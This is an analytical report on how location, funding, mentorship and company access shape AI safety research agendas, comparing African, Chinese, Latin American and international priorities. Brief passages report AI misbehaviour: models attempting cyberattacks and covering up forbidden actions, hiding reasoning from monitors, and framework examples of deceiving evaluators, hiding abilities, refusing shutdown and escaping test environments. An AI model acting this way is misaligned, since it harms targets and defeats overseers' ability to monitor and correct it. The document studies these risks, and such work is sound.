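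The two thresholds are almost the same, but crossing the first is much more plausible. Research money is scarcer in many countries outside North America and Europe, so funding could well be the main obstacle there. There is less reason to expect engineers in São Paulo or Seoul to be more enthusiastic about interviews and user studies than their social scientist colleagues.

The survey's least secure finding may be an uncontroversial one, that the loss of languages is a low and distant risk. Before collecting any answers, the team had classified it this way because it expected respondents to agree, and on the whole they did. More than nine in ten respondents worked in North America or Europe. People whose own language AI systems handle badly might have rated the risk higher.

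## Tracing how location turns into research priorities

A small network centered on the San Francisco Bay Area and London funds, trains and employs many of the people who work on catastrophic risks from AI. There is good evidence that this network influences what its members study, but much less that its location does, because members also tend to share employers, academic backgrounds, moral beliefs and access to computing power. Any of these could explain their choice of topics.

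Location could still strongly affect what researchers work on. A graduate who moves from Lagos to Berkeley may find a mentor there, hear about a grant from the mentor's friends, and end up at a company whose models outsiders can't inspect. Each step makes some topics easier to pursue and others harder.

### How the community recruits its members

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues described the network in a 2023 paper, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, which they later retitled *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk, and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) merged into one epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

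The team studied four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined student at an American university who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At every stage, the people who offer career help also have views about which problems matter. Prizes can also influence what people work on at low cost, since many people may work on the sponsor's question while the sponsor pays only the winners.

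Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into it through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved the same year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community kept going afterward, so it didn't depend entirely on that funder.

Their study describes how the community maintains itself, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Every research field has favorite books, meeting places and awards, and the team deliberately left out AI ethics and other neighboring communities. Much of the recruiting also happens online, where someone in Lagos can read the same posts as someone in Berkeley.

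Members of the community also disagree more than an outsider might expect. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how advanced AI might go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer, a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer had expected fewer of them to oppose the standard views.

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees where the community should direct more resources, and 59 people agreed to make their answers public. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly toward devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. One critic objected that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their views and then promoted memos about human takeovers. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and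 that many people had probably answered before reading them. The survey is a poor guide to the whole field's views, but even this selected group didn't simply endorse the traditional agenda.

### One large funder and many papers without it

The conference count described earlier, of about 2,300 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, gives some idea of who pays for the research. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is credited in 120 of the papers. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

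Influence over AI safety research seems to be concentrated, because researchers who want a philanthropic grant have one main place to apply. The opinions of that funder's fairly small staff could therefore affect which projects go ahead. The staff wouldn't need to reject many unusual proposals, because applicants may guess what the funder likes and propose that.

But 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026, only the 150 mentioned earlier (16%) had a known link to a dedicated organization or funder. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organizations, but correcting for this would raise the share to only around 17%. More than four-fifths of the papers came from people with no apparent tie to the dedicated community. Even a funder that completely controlled its grantees' topics would not set the topics of most conference papers on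 AI safety.

Neither figure measures the influence of ideas. A doctoral student in Seoul with a government scholarship may study interpretability because Anthropic made the subject popular. The count would record no link to the network that influenced the choice. It also counts papers, though spending would be a better measure of funding. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes several weeks of work for MATS in spring 2026 to estimate the headcount and annual spending of every AI safety organization.

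One could learn more by comparing the topics of linked and unlinked papers. If the topics differed a lot, preferences within the network would seem to have little effect on outsiders. If they were similar, the network might have set everyone's agenda, or both groups might have found the same problems interesting. The compilers reported topics and links separately in their summary, but they released their data, so the comparison would be easy to make.

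### What mentors offer trainees

Mentors influence research topics more directly than most funders do. Bo and colleagues heard in interviews that some junior researchers avoid studies with human subjects because their advisers discourage such work.

Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four training programs: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labeled each project or stream with its research themes and treated it as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn. This is a sensible way to see what the programs steer people toward, but it can't show what the trainees would have studied otherwise, because someone who already wanted to work on interpretability will naturally apply to an interpretability mentor.

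Mentors and organizations steer fellows' choice of projects to varying degrees. At the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley organization that takes MATS fellows, the mentor and fellow choose a project that fits the center's goals and the fellow's preferences, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In a larger MATS stream with many mentors, fellows hear project pitches and may also pitch their own. Anthropic is more explicit about putting its own priorities first, and its fellows investigate some of the company's "highest priority" safety questions. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

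Anthropic's list of research areas closely resembles that of the large MATS stream, which is unsurprising because MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, as well as from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Both lists include:

- AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers.
- Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them.
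- Model welfare, which asks whether AI systems can be harmed.

Yet of the 2,300 conference papers, 657 were mainly about interpretability and only 9 about control, 5 about model organisms and 2 about AI welfare. Some of the difference between the fellowships and the conferences must come from where people publish, and some of these topics are very new. Still, conference research has not followed the fellowships' priorities so far.

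The programs also steer people toward research itself. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost every entry program is for researchers, although people in the field broadly agree that research isn't the most neglected career. A newcomer who would be good at running an organization or persuading legislators has fewer obvious ways to enter the field.

The MATS fellowship shows why it's hard to isolate the effect of place. Fellows receive a monthly stipend of $5,000 and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. A fellow who arrives from Nairobi gets a new city, a new mentor and a much larger budget at once. If that person's research changes, any of the three could be the cause.

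SPAR, by contrast, is remote and part-time. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 three-month projects, with mentors from organizations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. A trainee in Nairobi can join one without relocating, but the mentors' organizations may still determine most of the topics.

### Where researchers earn their standing

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. New work often appears first as a preprint or on a forum such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and, in doing so, may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its weaknesses. This could help or hurt outsiders. A good post can establish an unknown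 researcher who has no university job, but the writer has to know what forum readers already believe and find interesting.

The lack of a central conference also makes the field hard to study fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. For ethics, they took every paper from the two main conferences. For safety, they reused 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and collected another 1,397 from 35 well-known laboratories and from individual researchers. About 78% of the safety papers therefore come from people and organizations that earlier authors had recognized as part of the field. The only Chinese groups on the list of laboratories are at Tsinghua University.

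Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from more capable systems. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of laboratories may have exaggerated the contrast, because it includes groups that exist to study extreme future risks. A broader definition of safety, such as ETO's, would add many papers about ordinary failures in systems already in use.

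Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept the 6,442 on safety or ethics, and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Judging from the other numbers in the paper, the figure would have been about 51% if authors had chosen partners without regard to field.

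That is a large gap, but the method probably makes the fields look more separate than they are. Just over half of the authors in the network used a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. The paper reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their field. If the network contains only those two groups, these percentages produce exactly the overall 83.1%, so the team seems to have left the mixed authors out or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields, and assigning them to a side would count many of them as specialists.

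Roytburg and Miller also stress that the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they randomly shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific collaborators. Their best evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorships, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

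Co-authorship doesn't show whose ideas researchers use. Citations would be a better measure, but Roytburg and Miller avoided them as a noisy signal. In ETO's counts, the American share is larger among the most-cited safety articles than among all safety articles, which suggests that American work gets more attention. This could be because the work is better, because its authors are better connected, or because other researchers copy what prominent American companies do.

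Neither of these comparisons of safety and ethics recorded where the authors lived, but they do show that the two groups choose different problems. AI ethics is also a heavily Western field, and many of its researchers live in the same countries as safety researchers, so living in the West can't be enough to determine someone's agenda. Roytburg and Miller attribute much of the split to disagreements about risk and evidence. Critics of safety research say it diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming, while critics of ethics research say that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to implement.

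### Company models and company priorities

Some of the most important safety questions are about models that only their developers can fully inspect. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how this affected Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the field's best-known research groups. The team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks, but over the past year it has shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months.

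One reason Lindsey gives is that Anthropic's models had attempted cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to know why. The team also worried that reading a model's written reasoning would become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so researchers who want to know what such a model is "thinking" have to examine its internal activity directly.

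These reasons have little to do with life in San Francisco. A team in Singapore with the same employer, models and incidents might well have made the same decision. Without access to those models, it could not have done the same investigations, however interested it was. It could have studied openly available models, which would answer many scientific questions but would not explain why Claude did something in a particular incident.

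Companies also influence work that other people lead. In the conference count, Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 safety papers but led only 42, because they often mentor or co-author with outsiders. OpenAI's staff appear on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Even if none of these papers overlapped, the three companies would have contributed to only 10% of the total. Their reports and products may affect the agenda far more than their conference papers do, but that effect is hard to measure.

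### Separating place from its rivals

The explanations make different predictions when only one part of a researcher's situation changes. For example, a researcher in Nairobi might move to Berkeley, or might stay at home and get a mentor there.

| What mainly determines the topic | Moves to Berkeley with the same mentor, employer and budget | Stays in Nairobi and gets a Berkeley mentor |
|---|---|---|
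| Location | Topic changes | No change |
| Mentor or employer | No change | Topic changes |
| Access to computing power | No change | Changes only if the mentor provides it |
| Academic discipline or moral beliefs | No change at first | No change at first |

Real moves rarely fit a single column, and beliefs can change after a few months among new colleagues. Employer is also an alternative explanation to location if Anthropic's researchers would choose the same topics anywhere, but it is part of location's effect if people have to live near the office to get the job. In the second case, a study that compared only people with the same employer would remove that part of the effect and could wrongly conclude that location hardly matters.

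Someone deciding whether to move to Berkeley would want to know whether moving there changes what people study, for whatever reason. A funder deciding whether remote jobs would be enough would need to know whether moving would still have that effect if people could get the same job, mentor and computers at home.

### What a causal test would need

To answer the first question, one could follow researchers who move and compare them with similar researchers who don't:

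effect of moving = (change in movers' topics) − (change in stayers' topics)

Suppose interpretability makes up 20% of the movers' papers before they leave and 50% afterward. Over the same years, it rises from 20% to 35% among those who stay. The estimated effect of moving is 30 − 15, or 15 percentage points. Without the stayers for comparison, one would attribute all 30 points to the move.

The comparison group is essential because the whole field is changing quickly. Safety papers rose from 1.0% of papers at the three big machine-learning conferences in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. Someone who moved to Berkeley in 2023 might be doing more safety research now even if they had moved to Bristol instead.

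The main difficulty is that people often move *because* they want to work on a topic. One solution is to compare applicants who narrowly got into an in-person fellowship with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should have similar abilities and interests, so any later difference in their topics would probably be due to the program. This would still combine the effects of the city, the mentor and the money, but repeating the comparison for a remote program with the same mentors and computing budget would help separate them.

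Another test would compare grant recipients who live in different countries but work in the same discipline and received similar amounts from the same funder. If the recipients in Kenya and California work on the same things, the funder probably matters more than the place. However, funders choose proposals they like, which would make the winners look alike wherever they live. The test should also include rejected proposals and, ideally, a record of what all the applicants were working on before they heard about the grant.

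Some of the necessary data exists. Publication databases show when a researcher's employer changes, and *Where do AI safety fellows go* assembles data on more than 600 former fellows. It suggests using the data to find out which programs lead to jobs at which companies. It also lists counterfactual impact as a question for the data, but its author admits to not yet knowing how to answer it.

### The case for a concentrated start

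A test might find that moving to Berkeley strongly affects what people study. That would not show that Berkeley's agenda is wrong.

Only a few people may work on a problem at first. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were worried about superintelligent machines when few others were. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at American universities and AI companies, turned such worries into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check.

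A short shared list of problems can speed up research because people who work on the same problem can compare methods, reuse one another's tests and notice when a result doesn't hold up. The list also gives newcomers somewhere to start. That probably helped attract the outsiders who now write most conference papers on safety, though the spread of chatbots would have attracted many of them anyway.

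As in many fields, an early focus can outlast the reasons for it. Mentors teach the subjects they know, their students become mentors, and funders find it easier to judge a proposal on a familiar topic. How much harm this does depends on whether the neglected problems look different to people in other places. Reward hacking is much the same problem in California and Kenya, so it matters little where the first people to study it lived. But a researcher who speaks no Hausa may never find out that a model gives dangerous medical advice only in that language.

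## Comparing the priorities set in different regions

Priorities differ between regions, as expected if location shapes what people in AI safety work on, but the differences don't follow a simple split between the West and everywhere else. African researchers and governments mostly discuss harms AI can already cause, such as spreading disinformation during elections. Chinese institutions discuss those harms and also treat loss of control over AI as a serious danger.

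### An agenda for Africa

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) argues that African views have had little influence on the global debate about AI safety. Seven of its 25 authors work at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, four at a Ghanaian university, and five at institutions in Europe or Canada.

The team sorts risks into the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts. Under malicious use, it covers surveillance, election manipulation, fraud, online abuse of women and the influence of foreign technology companies. Under malfunction, it covers unreliable and biased systems, and under systemic risks, job losses and environmental damage. Some of these problems are worse in Africa than elsewhere. Kenya and Ghana, for example, have built industries on outsourced office work, which AI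 could make unnecessary.

Segun and colleagues don't rank the risks, but their recommendations give some idea of what they consider urgent. They ask for:

- AI policies based on human rights, with priority for the most vulnerable people.
- An African AI Safety Institute.
- Public education about AI.
- An early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
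- An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

None of the five is specifically about AI systems escaping human control. One of the paper's headings includes "loss of control", but the text under it is about dangers such as armed groups hijacking military technology.

Still, the paper shares much with the agenda set in Berkeley and London. Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, and they call the risks from frontier models "universal", while adding that the effects will be unequal. They also want the proposed institute to test frontier models, which would require far more computing power than African researchers usually have. They report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

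### African governments put growth first

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines how African governments talk about AI. It rates the attention given to development and safety in 35 speeches and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, and in the national strategies of thirteen countries. All thirteen strategies rated high on development, but only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, rated high on safety, and six rated low.

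When governments did discuss risks, they usually meant near-term ones such as disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. Iluobe and Selvan found very little discussion of what they call structural safety, which covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democracy, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

The line between the two kinds of risk is blurry. Iluobe and Selvan class technological dependence as a structural risk, but they present Kenya's concerns about "data colonialism" and the power of big platforms as examples of near-term risks. Ratings also vary with the type of document. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety, while its leaders' speeches rated low.

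One explanation for the neglect is that safety is a luxury good. A government short of hospitals and electricity may sensibly deal with those shortages before uncertain risks. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm. They add that large technology companies influence which issues governments take up, so the neglect isn't purely a local choice. That is plausible, but they don't trace any particular speech or strategy to lobbying.

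The study has no comparison group either. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not the only region that puts adoption ahead of governance, and rating European or American speeches in the same way might produce similar results.

### Loss of control in Chinese documents

China's latest national statement on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may follow it, according to a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

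Like the African governments, TC260 puts development first, calling promoting AI innovation its top priority. But one of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. It also calls for prompt action on risks to human survival, and for research toward shared international norms on catastrophic risks. Its examples, which would be familiar to a safety researcher in Berkeley, include models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse to shut down or break out of a test environment into real systems.

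This concern has grown over several years. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noticed more worry about loss of control, and about misuse of openly available models, in the 2025 version of the framework. That July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published their own framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk, for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

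The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) ranks risks more explicitly. The conference is a Chinese-led organization, and everyone in the report's writing group works for it or at a Chinese institution. The group compared five areas of risk by the strength of the evidence and the severity of the harm. It ranked three as the most pressing because they are already doing substantial damage: crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. The harm to jobs, education and independent thinking builds up more slowly. Most of the evidence for catastrophic and existential risks comes from tests of models and expert judgment.

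In its report, the World Internet Conference recommends matching the response to how urgent a problem is and how severe its consequences could be. It recommends rapid containment for fraud that spreads quickly but does limited damage in each case, and long-term monitoring for gradual changes in the job market. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it says developers should test for dangerous abilities before release and keep a way to shut the system down. It also urges caution about research that could lead to superintelligence until people know how to control it.

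### Southeast Asia and Latin America

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI scientists from several countries developed the Singapore Consensus to set out research priorities for general-purpose AI. It covers risk assessment, development and control. Despite its name, it is better evidence of what an international group of scientists can agree on than of what people in Southeast Asia want.

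Latin America's main regional statement is the Santiago Declaration of October 2023. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) traces the region's joint efforts to this declaration, which emphasizes Indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage. The declaration recognizes the need to reduce risks but doesn't sort them into categories. Bills in Argentina, Chile and Mexico take a risk-based approach similar to the European Union's AI Act. The Mexican bill would also require a regulator's approval before anyone deploys an AI system, and copyright holders' consent before a developer trains on their work.

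| | Main risks | Proposed methods | Proposed institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| African researchers | Election disinformation, surveillance, foreign dependence, fraud, job losses | Human rights policies, public education, early warnings in many languages | African AI Safety Institute, annual African Union forum |
| Chinese standards committee | Loss of control, misbehaving agents, cyberattacks, loss of foreign supplies | Grading of risks, supervised trials, monitoring and emergency response | International bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization |
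| Chinese-led conference | Crime, false information, failures in critical systems, possible catastrophe | Tests before release, shared incident reports | Joint arrangements between governments, companies and researchers |
| Singapore Consensus | Risks from general-purpose AI | Research on risk assessment, development and control | Research priorities only |
| Latin American declaration and bills | Loss of cultural heritage, high-risk uses of AI | Risk tiers, consent for training data | Approval by a regulator (Mexican bill) |

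The table compares different kinds of documents, which could explain some of the differences. A bill has to specify who enforces it, for example, while a list of research priorities doesn't.

Concern about dependence on foreign technology is the clearest example of a priority that reflects location. Segun and colleagues worry about African reliance on American and Chinese cloud companies. TC260 lists export controls that cut off access to chips and software as a safety risk. An American laboratory has much less reason to see American export controls that way.

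### The Invisibility Hypothesis

Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that discussions of artificial general intelligence often treat its social effects as the same for everyone. They expect the effects to depend on whether people leave records that a computer can check.

Lechuga López and Lara fear that AI could shut large numbers of people in Latin America, Africa and South Asia out of the economy without automating their jobs. For example, if banks and insurers let AI decide whom to serve, a market trader in Lagos who deals in cash and keeps accounts in a notebook has nothing the system can verify, so it rejects the trader's loan application. Without the loan, the trader does less business and builds up even fewer records, which makes the next application weaker.

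The evidence for both claims is thin. Lechuga López and Lara don't count how many discussions of general AI ignore regional differences, and they cite economists for the idea that countries could follow very different paths. Their only data are three maps of income per person, political corruption and population. The maps show that most people live in regions with lower incomes and weaker institutions, but they would look the same if AI were making loans easier to get. That could well happen in some places. For instance, a lender that can analyze mobile payments might approve traders whom banks used to reject.

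One could test the hypothesis by comparing loan approvals for informal and salaried workers with similar repayment records, before and after lenders adopt AI. If approvals fell only for the informal workers, that would be good evidence of the exclusion that Lechuga López and Lara describe.

They also expect wealthy, well-connected people in poor countries to remain included, so the divide would exist within countries as well as between them. A safety institute in Nairobi staffed by graduates with bank accounts might overlook the problem as easily as one in London.

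The complaint that researchers assume uniform effects applies more to some AI risks than to others. Extinction would affect everyone, so researchers who study only extinction can largely ignore differences between countries. But a cyberattack on banks would affect Stockholm differently from a town where most people use cash.

### Public opinion in different countries

People in North America and Europe tend to be more nervous about AI than people in much of Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous.

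These attitudes can change quickly. In India, the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a year. With an average sample of about 770 people per country, a year-to-year change has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Excitement there rose by 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Trust in government may explain some of the differences. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of people in Singapore. People may worry less about a technology if they expect someone competent to supervise it.

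Surveys in poorer countries often miss people who aren't online. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. But Stanford HAI reports population-wide data showing that AI use is higher in richer countries. The results probably conflict because the online survey reached an unusual group of workers. In Nigeria, the respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

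The survey team found that the differences between countries remained after it controlled for age and education. These controls help if the sample has too few older people or people without degrees, but they can't show what people without internet access think. If 40% of a country's adults are online and 80% of those are optimistic about AI, the optimistic share of all adults could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

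A region's public can also disagree with the people who write its agenda. Segun and colleagues consider job losses a major risk for Africa, but in an Ipsos poll more than 60% of Nigerian respondents expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States, 67% expected the opposite.

### Is extinction a Western worry?

Some critics see the focus on extinction as a Western preoccupation that draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Others reply that a catastrophe would affect everyone and that researchers outside the West are worried too.

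The Chinese documents are strong evidence that the concern isn't only Western. The AI Impacts survey is weaker evidence, since respondents educated in Asia gave higher extinction estimates on only one of two similar questions. The public surveys are less useful because Ipsos asked how people felt about AI products and services, and a person can be excited about a translation app and still think advanced AI might kill everyone.

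Africa seems to fit the critics' view better, since its governments rarely discuss advanced AI escaping human control. But their speeches neglect present harms in favor of economic growth. They barely mention extinction, so it can't be taking attention away from anything else there, though it could in Berkeley or at international summits. Segun and colleagues are similarly concerned that powerful countries will concentrate on technical questions and overlook AI's social and economic effects. None of the documents measures whether spending more money or attention on one kind of risk leaves less for the other.

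China also builds much more advanced AI than Africa does. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models. A government whose companies build frontier models has an obvious reason to ask whether anyone can control those models. If this is the main reason the two regions' priorities differ, Western countries without major AI companies should have priorities closer to Kenya's than to China's. Rating Portugal's national strategy with the same method, for example, could test this.

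Agreement between regions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the people who write these documents have ties to one another. A Cambridge researcher helped lead the World Internet Conference's program on AI safety. British and Canadian development programs funded the African agenda, and Iluobe and Selvan thank attendees of an effective altruism conference in London for inspiring some of their ideas. This objection applies less to TC260's framework, because a Chinese state regulator guided it, but the framework was still a response to some of the same research and incidents as the other documents.

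Several of these authors reject the idea that the field must choose between present and future harms. Iluobe and Selvan call the two kinds of safety complementary. In their view, disinformation weakens democratic oversight, which makes it easier for a small group to use AI to gain power. TC260 puts escape from human control in the same category as AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. The World Internet Conference accepts that limited resources require trade-offs, but it bases them on urgency and severity and keeps both kinds of risk on its list.

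Little is still known about what African and Latin American researchers think about the risk of human extinction from AI, because the AI Impacts survey had too few respondents in those regions. Asking a few hundred researchers at conferences in both regions the survey's question about this would help settle whether they share the worry.

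## Counting seats where international AI safety priorities are set

The official bodies that deal with AI safety range from a network of ten members to a UN forum open to every country. The network is mostly Western and has no member from Latin America or South Asia. The UN's bodies are far more balanced, but a country with a seat can still have little influence over their recommendations.

To judge how well a body represents a region, one has to ask three separate questions:

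- Who is a member?
- Who writes the text?
- Whose proposals appear in it?

Suppose 100 countries belong to a body, but officials from only three of them draft its report. If the draft includes a testing fund that Ghana asked for, Ghana influenced the report without writing any of it. If nothing in the draft came from the other 97 countries, their membership made little difference to the report. Tracing proposals is harder than counting members or drafters, because several countries may ask for the same thing.

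### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator.

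The members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble*, published before the launch, and the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) list the same ten. Six of the ten are Western, and France counts twice because it is also in the EU. Together the members have about a seventh of the world's population.

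In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators of AI. AISI doesn't say which members drafted it or what each proposed, but three shorter texts have named authors. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them, Canada's about what information evaluators should share, and France's about what to prioritize when time and computing power are short. Kenya wrote none of them, although a shortage of computing power is presumably a bigger problem there than in France. Three texts are too few to show a pattern, and Kenya did take part in the network's joint language tests.

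### Systems already in use

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) object more to what the network's members test than to who belongs to it. They say safety institutes examine frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, while almost nobody checks the AI systems that already help decide who gets welfare or medical attention in the Global South (Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia). Their paper comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit if more governments and funders wanted them.

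An Eticas audit found problems with a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk, so that local offices could decide whom to help first. The model actually predicted whether a child would enter a program that separates children from their families. Its developers reported a score of 0.94, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen separated child as riskier than a randomly chosen other child 94% of the time. But at the cutoff that triggered an alert, it flagged only 73% of the separated children. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had left out of its training data. Eticas delivered the audit in 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

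Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in the whole Global South over ten years. The number depends on what qualifies, since they describe eight audits, two of them unreleased, and more than 25 lighter assessments, but any of these totals is small next to 234.

The comparison with richer countries is weaker because it relies on a count of 524 British firms that sell AI assurance services, not a count of published audits. Counting British audits by the same rules would show how much better off the UK is.

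Two of the paper's statements about international bodies are also wrong. It gives the network eleven members, with Kenya and Singapore the only two from the Global South, but the official lists have ten members in total. This hardly affects the argument, because the Global South's share is 20% instead of 18%. It matters more that Singapore, one of the two, is among the richest countries in the world.

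The other error is calling the International AI Safety Report the network's first report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard treat the report's focus on frontier models as evidence of the network's priorities, but it isn't evidence of them if the network didn't produce the report. Their main argument still holds because it rests on the institutes' mandates. Singapore's text on testing whole systems suggests some movement toward what they want, though testing a system in a realistic setting is different from finding out how it has affected the people it scores.

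### Advisers to the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has a much broader base than the network. According to the July 2025 version of the UK government's notice, the report's advisory panel consists of representatives from the 30 nations invited to the UK AI Safety Summit, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Brazil and Chile, which are not in the network, had each nominated an academic. Australia, which is in the network, had not yet nominated anyone.

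These nominees advise the report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on its content and promote the findings at home. A separate team writes the report, so the list of 30 nations doesn't show where the writers work. One could sort the writers by their employers' countries, as the Emerging Technology Observatory does for research articles, and compare the result with the list of nominating countries.

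If most of the writers work in three or four countries, the nominees from elsewhere would mainly comment on a draft whose topics other people had chosen. Their comments can be valuable, since an adviser in São Paulo may know of evidence that the writers missed, but it's easier to get a paragraph added to a draft than to change its topics. The UN's climate panel publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and doing the same here would show whose suggestions the writers accepted.

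### Forty experts at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the UN, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

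The next table compares the panel with the institute network. It covers 39 of the panel's 40 experts and combines information from IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the UN's *Panel Members* and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The last column gives the panel's representation ratios relative to world population.

| Region | Network members | UN panel members | Share of world population | Panel's ratio |
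|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1 | 8 | 19% | 1.1 |
| Asia, including the Middle East | 3 | 12 | 59% | 0.5 |
| Europe, including Russia | 3 | 11 | 9% | 3.1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 4 | 8% | 1.3 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 3 | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0.6% | 4.3 |

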